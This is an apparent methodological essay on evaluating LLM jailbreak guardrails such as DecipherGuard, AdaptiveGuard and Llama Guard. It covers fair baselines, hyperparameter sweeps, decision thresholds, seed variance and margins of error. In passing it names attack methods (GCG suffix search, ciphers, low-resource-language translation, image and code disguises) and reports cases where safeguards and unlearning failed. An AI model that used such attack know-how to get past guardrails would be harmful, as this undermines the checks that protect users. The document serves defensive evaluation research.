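For a company that cannot fine-tune a model, the layer adds 18.58 points and almost no false alarms on plain-English messages. For a company that has already fine-tuned Llama Guard, the layer adds only 1.74 points. It would block about 260 more of the 15,000 test prompts, but it would also block about 200 more of every 100,000 harmless messages and require running a translation model. A better learning rate for the version without the layer might erase that 1.74-point gain.

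A company that runs Llama Guard as supplied can use the headline comparison of 94.05% with 57.65% to estimate what it might gain by switching. The comparison is weak evidence for the new design, because fine-tuning alone, an existing technique, produces 34.66 points of the 36.40-point difference.

### Giving a baseline the same help

A fair baseline has everything the new system has except the part under test. To test the deciphering layer, researchers would compare DecipherGuard with Llama Guard fine-tuned on the same attack prompts. To compare DecipherGuard with another open-weight guardrail, they would fine-tune that guardrail on those prompts too. They cannot retrain a commercial service such as OpenAI Moderation, but they can put the deciphering layer in front of it.

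The AdaptiveGuard experiment came closer to this standard. Yang and colleagues updated two sizes of Llama Guard in the same way, and on the same attack prompts, as their own guardrail. Llama Guard needed a median of four updates to reach its best DSR, compared with two for AdaptiveGuard. Without this baseline, the experiment would have compared AdaptiveGuard only with guardrails that were never updated.

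The comparison was still not fully equal. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% on ordinary prompts, against 80% for the larger Llama Guard. Those prompts came from the validation set of Aegis, a public collection. The researchers had trained AdaptiveGuard on the Aegis training set, so familiarity with the source could explain the five-point difference. They also used the same learning rate and rank for models of 137 million and eight billion parameters, and those settings may suit one model better than the other.

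### Templates, precision and other small details

A baseline can also score lower because the researchers ran it incorrectly. Young tested five guardrails with seven prompt templates each, including templates written for other guardrails. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point across templates, while ShieldGemma 2B's varied by 20.7. Using one template for every guardrail could therefore be unfair, because it could lower the accuracy of some far more than others.

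In Young's study, Qwen3Guard classified only 33.8% of the newly written prompts correctly, which counts against Young's view that its stability is a sign it learned general safety concepts. Changing the template tests whether a guardrail still works with different instructions, not whether it recognises unfamiliar requests.

Beyer and colleagues measured how such details affect an attack. They ran GCG, which searches for suffixes, on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts and made small changes to the software, including one to the filter that rejects strings no user could type. They describe every version as a genuine attempt that a competent team might make.

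| Chat template | Filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Default in the Hugging Face software library | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | Standard | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Allows unusual characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A system message contains the standing instructions that precede the user's prompt. The ASR was 47% without a system message and ranged from 71% to 85% with one. Two papers could therefore report very different ASRs for the same attack on the same model.

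The table is less informative about individual settings. With 100 prompts, an ASR of 77% has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance could explain most of the differences among the top five rows. The 71% and 85% versions also differ in template and precision. With the same template, lower precision changed the ASR by only six points. The 30-point drop without a system message is too large to be due to chance.

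In another test, on Llama 2 7B, the ASR fell from 91% to 63% when the attack software failed to account for an invisible whitespace token that the model produces before every reply. Guardrail software can have similar faults. DecipherGuard's verdict is the first token it generates, but for untuned Llama Guard the researchers looked for "unsafe" anywhere in the first line of output. The two rules should normally agree, but a whitespace token before the verdict would cause only the first rule to miss it.

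Small changes can also reverse a conclusion about a defence. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examined two published safeguards designed to survive changes to a model's weights. One was supposed to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Under the original evaluation, the protected model scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat template and read its full written answers, it scored above 45%, which showed that the model still had the knowledge and the original format had hidden it. A later version of the safeguard did not show this jump, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

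Qi and colleagues also reran three of the original durability tests five times each. The inventors had reported accuracies of about 25% in two of the tests and about 45% in the other. In all three, the highest accuracy among the reruns exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's. The published figures were within the range of the reruns, so the inventors had not misreported them, but they had given only one result per test, which hid how much the accuracy varied between runs.

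The inventors' main table gave the mean over 28 test configurations. Two of them used a method that largely defeated the safeguard, but they had only 7% of the weight in the average. Most of the others were variations on a single approach. As with attack families, the average depends on which settings the researchers included.

### Choosing the decision threshold

Most guardrails compute a score and block a prompt when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the DSR and the FAR, so a guardrail can appear stronger than another because it blocks more readily. Comparing DSRs at an equal FAR removes this advantage.

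Llama Guard has no explicit threshold, but researchers can calculate a score from the probabilities it assigns to its two possible verdicts:

score = Pr(unsafe) / (Pr(safe) + Pr(unsafe))

Choosing the more probable verdict is the same as blocking when the score exceeds 0.5. Researchers could lower that threshold until untuned Llama Guard's FAR rose from 0.13% to DecipherGuard's 1.12%, which would either raise Llama Guard's DSR or leave it unchanged.

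Fine-tuning only on "unsafe" examples may have raised the model's scores on all kinds of prompts. If that was its only effect, lowering Llama Guard's threshold would achieve the same result without training. Fine-tuning probably did more, but the published figures do not show how much of the 36-point lead would remain at an equal FAR.

Researchers should set the threshold on validation data and keep it fixed during testing. For a target FAR of 1%, they would score 5,000 safe validation prompts, choose a threshold that 50 of them exceed, and then measure both the DSR and the FAR on the test set. A small set of safe prompts makes the threshold imprecise. With 2,000 prompts, 1% is only 20 false alarms, and observing 20 is compatible with a true FAR from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

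Choosing the threshold or any other setting on the test set inflates the result, just as choosing attack settings on it does. If 20 settings are equally good and their measured DSRs have independent errors with a standard error of one point, the highest DSR will be about 1.9 points too high on average. In the AdaptiveGuard study, Yang and colleagues used 2,004 prompts to compare four ways of detecting unfamiliar prompts at three thresholds each. They then reported the best combination's F1 score, 96.1%, on the same prompts. The inflation is probably small with that many prompts, but choosing the combination on a separate validation set would have avoided it.

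A threshold chosen on someone else's data can be badly wrong. Yang and colleagues took the threshold for their perplexity filter from earlier work, which had chosen it to keep false alarms within 1%. On the Alpaca prompts, the filter's FAR was 26.75%, or 535 false alarms instead of at most 20. Even with a corrected threshold, the filter would still rank last in the comparison. Flagging fewer prompts could not raise its DSR above 28.67%, so at a FAR of 1% its combined score would be at most √(0.2867 × 0.99), or 53%.

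*UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that a guardrail would decide at least 80% of development prompts itself and refer the rest for review. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version not specially trained to calibrate its confidence decided only 34% to 42% of prompts itself.

Updating the underlying model can also change the FAR at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold for a FAR of 1%, then updated the language model without changing the classifier or threshold. The FAR at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

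The AUC never changed by more than 0.006 in these cases, so a researcher who monitored only the AUC would have noticed nothing. Adding the same amount to every score pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold but doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same. In the nine cases from the first phase of the study, resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the FAR back to its target without any new labels.

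Equal-FAR comparisons are not always possible. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that commercial services such as Azure Content Safety return verdicts without scores. Researchers can instead measure the service's FAR on validation prompts and set the other guardrails to match it. Some open models have a similar limitation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. This left few usable thresholds, and the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall at a FAR of 1%.

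A new threshold also cannot fix a guardrail that misranks prompts. Alderete and colleagues' trained classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while a general model with eight billion parameters, given only instructions, flagged 2% to 3%. Some of the classifiers also ranked prompts less accurately than this larger model on two content-safety collections, so moving their thresholds would not have closed the gap there.

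### Designing a sweep

A sweep repeats an experiment over a planned range of settings. The table gives a sweep design for DecipherGuard. Its ranges include values used for other guardrails, such as the rank of 16 and the three or four epochs in *Aegis2.0* (2025).

| Setting | Values | Extra training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Seven values from 0.00001 to 0.001, each about 2.2 times the last | Yes |
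| Rank | 8, 16 and 32, with α/r held at 4 | Yes |
| Batch size | 1 and 8, with a new search over learning rates for each | Yes |
| Epochs | 1 to 5, saving the model after each | No |
| Threshold | Target FARs of 0.5%, 1% and 2% | No |
| Chat template | The guardrail's own and two reasonable rewordings | No |
| Precision | 16-bit and 8-bit | No |

Testing seven learning rates at each of three ranks takes 21 runs, and trying the larger batch size at one rank adds seven more. Both the full system and the version without the deciphering layer need this sweep, which brings the total to 56 runs. That is about 54 hours at the 58 minutes per run that Yang and colleagues reported, though five epochs may take longer. If that is too much, researchers should prioritize the learning rate, which takes 14 runs to sweep alone. If the best rate is at either end of the range, they should extend the range,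 since a better one may lie beyond it. Researchers short of memory can imitate a batch of eight by processing the prompts one at a time and accumulating their gradients before each update.

Every trainable method should get the same number of tuning runs, on the same training and validation prompts. If researchers instead try the same number of values for each setting, a new method with more settings gets more chances at a lucky result. For guardrails that nobody can retrain, researchers can still choose the template and, where scores are available, the threshold.

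The validation set must contain safe prompts as well as attacks. Yang and colleagues' validation set contained only attacks, and selecting settings by DSR alone would favour whichever version blocked the most prompts. A better rule is to choose the settings with the highest validation DSR at a FAR of 1%. Alderete and colleagues used their validation set only to choose learning rates. Researchers may also use a validation set to decide when to stop training and which saved model to keep, provided they do so for every method and don't use the test set for any of these choices.

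Once researchers have committed to one version, they can run every version on the test set. The headline result comes from the version they chose in advance. They should also report the lowest, median and highest DSR and FAR across the sweep, and how often the new method beat the baseline at matching settings. A defender controls the learning rate, so a poor result at one rate is a warning to others who train the guardrail, but an attacker can't exploit it. When an attacker controls the setting, the worst result matters most.

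Yang and colleagues address the threat from hyperparameters by documenting their settings in a replication package and averaging over five repetitions. Documentation lets other researchers rerun the experiment, find mistakes and try different values. But neither documenting the settings nor repeating the experiment with the same ones shows that the result would hold with different values.

A sweep can show this within the range it tests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make smaller models safer by training them on a larger model's responses, which instead made jailbreaks succeed more often. Poor training settings could have explained this result, so the researchers tried one to five epochs and several learning rates. No learning rate they tested improved safety overall. For DecipherGuard,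 even one run at each of five learning rates would give readers a first indication of how much the 94.05% depends on the learning rate of 0.0001.

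## Repeating the fine-tuning runs

Two fine-tuning runs with identical settings rarely produce identical models, so if DecipherGuard's DSR rose by a point at a new learning rate, the learning rate might not be the cause. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model five times and reported the average. How strongly that average supports a conclusion depends on what changed between the runs and how much their results differed.

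### Why identical settings give different results

Fine-tuning involves several random choices. LoRA normally fills one of its two added matrices with random numbers and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. The software then shuffles the training prompts, and a different order produces a different model because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Dropout adds a new random choice at every step.

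A seed fixes all these choices if the software stays the same, but not the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and rounds as it goes, so the order affects the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

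*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) lists this kind of rounding among the reasons a fixed seed and a temperature of zero do not guarantee identical outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds several others, including the GPU's model and software versions, and how many requests a server processes together.

Training can magnify tiny differences. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated an existing pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the two new runs differed from each other only in GPU arithmetic. The two resulting models were barely more alike in which jailbreak prompts worked on them than models pretrained with different seeds. Fine-tuning involves far fewer updates, so fine-tuning runs with the same seed probably stay closer together.

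| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed control it? | In DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the added matrices | Yes | Present |
| Order of the training prompts | Yes | Present |
| Dropout | Yes | Present, at a rate of 0.1 |
| Order of arithmetic on the GPU | No | Present |
| Sampling of outputs | Yes, apart from rounding | Absent, since the most probable word decides |
| Choice of fine-tuning prompts | Yes, if a seed draws the split | Not stated whether it changed |

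### Three ways to repeat an experiment

A paper that reports "five runs" may mean any of three procedures.

| What researchers repeat | What can change | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| The test, on one trained model | Output sampling and GPU arithmetic | How repeatable the measurement is |
| The fine-tuning, with new seeds | Also the starting values, prompt order and dropout | How much the result depends on luck in training |
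| The data split, followed by fine-tuning | Also the prompts in each set | How much it depends on which prompts the model trained on |

Rerunning the test may show no variation. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.00 for Llama Guard 3 over five runs. ReasoningShield, a guardrail that samples its outputs, had a standard deviation of about 0.22 points on one task. The paper concludes that its gains do not come from a lucky seed. This is reasonable for sampling seeds, but rerunning a finished model does not measure how much results vary with the training seed.

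*DynaGuard* (2025) reports very different results for the same model. Over repeated tests with different seeds, Llama Guard 3's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.53 to 5.70 points, depending on the benchmark. The most likely explanation is that one study sampled the model's outputs and the other used the most probable answer, so a paper needs to state which method it used.

The software used to test a fixed model can also change its score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports tests of one guardrail in two separate programs. On 945 chatbot replies, the second program recorded 15 more false alarms and one more missed harmful reply. Only about 61 replies were harmful, so these 16 extra errors lowered the F1 score from 0.756 to 0.671.

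Yang and colleagues say they repeated the fine-tuning, which rules out the first procedure. They do not say whether they changed the seed, the split or both. A new split would mainly change the fine-tuning data. Because 10% of the prompts are used for fine-tuning and 80% for testing, two random splits share on average 10% of their fine-tuning prompts but 80% of their test prompts.

### Retraining chat models with five seeds

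Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless material can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how reliably this effect can be measured. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they measured how much a chat model's safety depends on the training seed.

They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of two collections of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination of model and collection and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, which gave 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 saved models. They made another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions, for a total of 150.

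Each model then responded to 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and an automated judge decided which requests it had fulfilled. The harmfulness score is the share fulfilled, from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca raised this score substantially for both models. Training Llama on its own answers had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the new content, rather than the process of fine-tuning, caused most of the increase.

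The size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7 in this test, so some of that range comes from sampling. The contribution of sampling has an upper limit. At the midpoint of 0.775, the standard deviation over 440 requests is at most

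√(0.775 × 0.225 / 440) = 0.020

Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, and less if the model nearly always answers some requests and nearly always refuses others. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of five normally distributed results is 2.33 standard deviations, so the expected range from sampling alone is at most about 0.046. The observed range of 0.09 is about twice that.

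However, this case was the most extreme of many. Sampling alone would produce a range of 0.09 in about 1% of groups of five. The main experiment had 20 such groups at this temperature (two models, two datasets and five passes), so the chance of at least one range this wide could be as high as one in five. The tests at a temperature of zero are better evidence that the training seed affects scores, because they removed the sampling and models trained with different seeds still received different scores.

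On average, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. But the ranges across seeds for the two temperatures overlapped so much that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, researchers with only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

Other studies of chat models confirm that sampling alone can matter when there are few prompts. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested fixed models on 100 attack prompts with five sampling seeds and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points, close to the theoretical maximum of 5 points for that number of prompts.

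### Retraining guardrails

A guardrail that chooses between two words may vary less than a chat model that writes whole answers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) provides some direct evidence on this. It describes ARBITER, a guardrail that writes a short case for "safe" and another for "unsafe" before it decides. The researchers trained a version on each of three datasets, with three seeds each, and tested every version on all three datasets. The table gives the standard deviation, in points, of the F1 score for classifying prompts.

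| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| ToxicChat | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

These standard deviations are small compared with the differences that most guardrail papers report. They average 0.30 points where training and test data came from the same dataset and 0.55 where they did not. Unfamiliar data may make a guardrail's performance less predictable, but three seeds are too few to establish this, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times an estimate based on three runs.

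ARBITER's results make it plausible that DecipherGuard's runs also differed by only about a point, but they cannot confirm it, because the two systems differ in design and training data, and F1 and DSR measure different things.

### Rerunning a whole grid of guardrails and attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, repeated an entire guardrail experiment without retraining anything. They placed five guardrails in front of two chat models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. They tested each guardrail in three arrangements:

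- on its own
- behind a decoding layer, which transcribes images and restates disguised requests in plain English
- behind the same layer, with a second check on the text as it stood before the restatement

The decoding layer does much the same job as DecipherGuard's deciphering layer, but the chat model itself does the decoding. The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways and counted a request as a successful attack if any disguise worked. This gave 32 ASRs, including those for the two unguarded chat models.

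They then ran the whole grid twice more, and fixed their questions and decision rules before they had the new data. The chat models always chose the most probable word, so the variation came from the computing system, not from deliberate sampling. The table shows how much each result varied across the three runs, in percentage points. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the whole system refused.

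| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest range in ASR | 8 | 10 |
| Median range in ASR | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Largest range in over-refusal | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Median range in over-refusal | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger changes in ASR to how they counted successes. If only one disguise works on a request, a change in that result changes whether the request counts as a success. Each ASR is also based on 100 requests, compared with 200 prompts for over-refusal.

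The ASR can stay stable while many individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Those changes still matter to anyone studying which prompts get through. In a related comparison from the same study, the guardrail received identical text twice and the ASRs agreed to within 4 points, but the verdicts on as many as 19 of the 100 requests differed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar effect in chat models at a temperature of zero, where 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance over five seeds, although some of those switches came from the judge.

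Of the study's 20 comparisons between one arrangement and the next, 19 kept the same direction in all three runs. The exception was adding the decoding layer to Llama Guard 3 in front of InternVL3, which changed the ASR by +4, +13 and −3 points. From the first or second run alone, the researchers might have concluded that the layer did harm there. In front of Qwen2.5-VL, the layer raised Llama Guard 3's ASR in all three runs, by 8, 14 and 12 points. Adding the second check lowered the ASR for every guardrail on both chat models in every run.

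The researchers also repeated the grid on 100 new requests without changing any settings. None of the 32 ASRs differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple comparisons. The second check again lowered the ASR in all ten pairings of guardrail and chat model. The decoding layer lowered it by an average of 10.0 points, compared with 5.3 in the original run.

### What an audit found that reruns could not

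Zhang and colleagues also compared their software with the published descriptions of the attacks and defences. They found errors in their implementations of four attacks and two baseline defences. Two of these attacks belonged to the suite of eleven. One hides the request in code, and the other displays it as text in an image. They corrected the software and collected 76 sets of results again, each with 100 requests.

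The corrected attacks were stronger. In 17 of the 32 cases, the new ASR fell outside the range of three runs with the old attacks, and the largest change was 9 points. The supplement is inconsistent about the published reruns. One passage says all three runs used the old attacks, and another says they used the corrected ones. According to the second passage, the correction changed the largest ranges only slightly, so the approximate size of the variation is not in doubt.

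The errors could have affected 36 comparisons, 35 of which did not change significantly, but two claims changed in strength. The benefit of the decoding layer alone was no longer statistically significant for any guardrail after correction for multiple comparisons. The harm it did to Llama Guard 3 in front of Qwen2.5-VL became statistically significant.

Rerunning the old software would have reproduced the weak attacks every time. Even after the audit, 26 of the 100 classical Chinese attacks could not succeed, because the model translating the requests had refused and the attacks contained its refusal message. Zhang and colleagues left these 26 in to keep their two sets of requests comparable. They estimated that removing the classical Chinese attack altogether would change any ASR by at most 6 points.

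### What averaging does to the error

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between runs. Suppose a guardrail's DSR has a standard deviation of 3 points between fine-tuning runs, and the choice of test prompts adds a separate error of 2 points. If all n runs use the same test prompts, the total error of their average is

total error = √(3²/n + 2²)

The table shows this error for different numbers of runs. The last column gives the 95% interval for the average as a multiple of the measured standard deviation between runs. This interval covers variation between runs but not the error from the choice of prompts.

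| Runs | Total error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | Impossible to estimate |
| 3 | 2.6 points | ±2.48 standard deviations |
| 5 | 2.4 points | ±1.24 standard deviations |
| 10 | 2.2 points | ±0.72 standard deviations |
| 20 | 2.1 points | ±0.47 standard deviations |

Going from one run to five removes a third of the error, and going from five to twenty removes little more. Extra runs cannot bring the error below 2 points, because every run is tested on the same prompts and shares the error they introduce. After about five runs, adding new test prompts would reduce the error more than adding runs.

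For five runs, the 95% confidence interval is the mean ± 2.78 times the standard deviation divided by √5. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small because the researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same five results. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval is ±3.7 points.

Variation between the baseline's training runs also adds error to a comparison. *HARC* (2026) retrained its chat-model defence with three seeds, but most competing defences with only one. If every method has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the difference between a three-run average and a single run has a standard error of √(9/3 + 9) = 3.5 points. Training both methods three times would reduce it to 2.4.

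### What DecipherGuard's average leaves out

Yang and colleagues report neither the standard deviation of their five runs nor the individual results. An average DSR of 94.05% fits both of these invented sets of results:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 93.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.25% | 94.05% |
| Uneven | 97.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 86.25% | 94.05% |

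A company deploys a single model, so the interval for the average of five runs understates the uncertainty about how that model will perform. In the uneven set, the best model would let through about 375 of the 15,000 test prompts and the worst about 2,060. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the next single run extends 3.04 standard deviations either side of the mean, about two and a half times as wide as the interval for the average of five.

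The average limits how low the DSR could have been in the worst run. The five DSRs must add up to 470.25, and four of them can contribute at most 400, so the lowest was at least 70.25%. That is still well above untuned Llama Guard's 57.65%, so one or two lucky runs cannot explain DecipherGuard's lead over it. The same reasoning gives a weaker assurance about false alarms, since a single run could have reached a FAR of 5.6% with the average at 1.12%.

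The deciphering layer's 1.74-point improvement to the fine-tuned guardrail is much less certain. If both versions had five independent runs and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±1.46 standard deviations, which would exclude zero only if the standard deviation was below about 1.2 points. ARBITER's figures suggest that this is possible, but only DecipherGuard's individual results could show whether it is true.

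Even close agreement among the five runs would not rule out a bias they all share. All five used the same ten attacks, the same hyperparameters and plain-English safe prompts. They also started from the same Llama Guard weights, and Chang and colleagues' study of pretraining seeds suggests that the starting weights matter. They gave 75 pretrained models the same safety training, each with two different orders of the training examples, and tested the 150 chat models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

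| What differed between two models | Correlation in which prompts worked | Same attack template worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |

The models had only one billion parameters, and guardrails may behave differently from them. Still, repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds may reveal little about how DecipherGuard would perform if Meta had pretrained the underlying model again. The last column also shows that two models can agree closely overall but differ on which attack works best.

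### Planning and reporting the repeats

For DecipherGuard, researchers could draw five data splits and fine-tune with two seeds on each. Differences between the two seeds on one split would show the effect of randomness in training, and any additional differences between splits would show the effect of the data. Doing this with and without the deciphering layer would take 20 runs, or about 19 hours at 58 minutes each.

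Both versions should use the same splits and seeds so that researchers can compare them run by run. Researchers should first average the two seeds within each split, because runs on the same data are not independent, and then calculate the difference between the versions on each split. The mean of the five differences estimates the layer's effect, with a 95% interval of ±1.24 times their standard deviation. This interval is often narrower than one for two unrelated sets of runs, because a difficult split tends to lower both scores.

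Researchers should choose the seeds in advance and report every run, including any that fail. If they publish only the best of five runs, its DSR will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average by chance. For each run, they should give the DSR for every attack and the FAR, and state what changed between runs and whether the guardrail sampled its outputs. If they release one of the models, they should identify it and report its results alongside the average.

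Repeating runs can be expensive. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which cost $37.95 per model on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they compared different seeds only on Alpaca. They ask reviewers to recognise the trade-off between repeating runs and testing more models, since five runs of one model may be more informative than one run each of five models.

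## Choosing datasets and deciding how far the result reaches

The choice of test prompts adds an error that repeating the fine-tuning does not reduce. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. That interval accounts only for chance in drawing 150 prompts from a larger population of similar ones, so it does not cover prompts of a different kind.

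### How many prompts are enough

For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many prompts. Most of the datasets that Beyer and colleagues surveyed contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. The table gives the margin for a measured rate of 50%, where it is widest.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Margin in points |
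|---|---|---|
| PromptEngineering | 40 | ±15.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | ±9.8 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ±5.5 |
| HarmBench | 400 | ±4.9 |
| AdvBench | 520 | ±4.3 |
| HarmfulQA | 1,920 | ±2.2 |
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | ±1.7 |

Researchers often use only part of a dataset. The survey cites papers that tested 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and notes that many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all.

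Sets of safe prompts are small too. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet included 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. By Beyer and colleagues' reading of the chart, o1 handled 232 correctly and Claude 222, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). OpenAI's conclusion still held up because it had larger internal datasets, which outsiders cannot inspect.

Small datasets can be reasonable, because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt and 50 prompts are enough to establish a large effect. If one guardrail blocks 40 of 50 attack prompts and another blocks 10, the difference is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. If they block 45 and 42, the difference is 6 points, with a margin of about 13, which is too uncertain to tell which guardrail is better. These margins treat the two results as independent. In *Adding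 Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing systems prompt by prompt, which usually gives a narrower margin because both tend to fail on the same prompts.

Beyer and colleagues also cite evidence that 100 carefully selected questions can approximate a model's score on a knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions. Such a subset saves money, but it cannot reveal anything the full test would miss. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing each new dataset with a small fixed subset for quick experiments and using the full set for headline claims.

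### Ten versions of one request

The formula may understate the margin of error on DecipherGuard's DSR of 94.05%. The test set contains 15,032 attack prompts, which gives a margin of ±0.4 points if the prompts are independent. But they are versions of only 1,879 requests, about eight of each. If DecipherGuard fails to recognise a request as harmful in one disguise, it may be more likely to miss it in another.

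Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. The design effect measures how much the clustering inflates the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The eight versions are as informative as eight separate requests if ρ is 0, but seven of them add no information if ρ is 1, because all versions of a request then succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

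| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin on 94.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 15,032 | ±0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 8,842 | ±0.5 |
| 0.28 | 3.0 | about 5,100 | ±0.7 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1,879 | ±1.1 |

The value of 0.28 comes from a similar case, Miller's analysis of a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Allowing for the clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same adjustment tripled the standard error.

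Researchers who have the result for each prompt do not need to guess ρ. Miller gives a formula that calculates the clustered standard error directly:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 if the guardrail blocked prompt i and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average of these values. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts made from the same request. Each pair adds a positive amount if the two results match and a negative amount if they differ, so the error grows when versions of a request tend to be blocked or get through together.

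Clustering can be much more severe than in the DecipherGuard study. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems for screening prompts or responses. One of its attack sets contains 9,069 prompts, but a tool generated all of them from ten harmful requests and one harmless one. The false alarm rate on that set is therefore based on hundreds of disguised versions of a single harmless request.

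### Ten attacks as the sample

All the margins in the table, the widest of which is ±1.1 points, apply only if the attacks stay the same. A claim about jailbreak attacks in general needs a margin that allows for a different set of attacks, and the study has a sample of ten attacks from which to estimate it.

The paper gives exact DSRs for the three obfuscation attacks, and the other seven must average 97.22%. The calculation below sets all seven to that average, which gives the smallest possible spread.

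| Attack | DSR | Distance from 94.05% | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | 98.74% | +4.69 | 22.0 |
| Letter-shifting cipher | 84.91% | −9.14 | 83.5 |
| Translation into Zulu | 76.33% | −17.72 | 314.0 |
| Seven others | 97.22% each | +3.17 each | 70.2 in total |

The squares add up to 489.7. Dividing by 9 (one less than the number of attacks) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 7.38 points. With ten observations the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so

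margin = 2.26 × 7.38 / √10 = 5.3 points

Any differences among the seven would widen it. The margin is thus at least fourteen times the ±0.4 points that comes from counting prompts.

For DecipherGuard's 36.4-point lead over untuned Llama Guard, the same method gives a margin of error of at least 20 points. Because no DSR can exceed 100%, the margin can be at most about 33 points, whatever the seven unpublished pairs of DSRs are. The lead therefore stays above zero, but its size is very uncertain.

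These margins would have their usual meaning only if Yang and colleagues had drawn the ten attacks at random, but they chose them by judgement and trained on all ten. The ±5.3 points is best read as showing how much the average depends on the attacks in the list, and it may badly understate the error for new attacks. Ten attacks is also few for standard methods. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for one common type of correction, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

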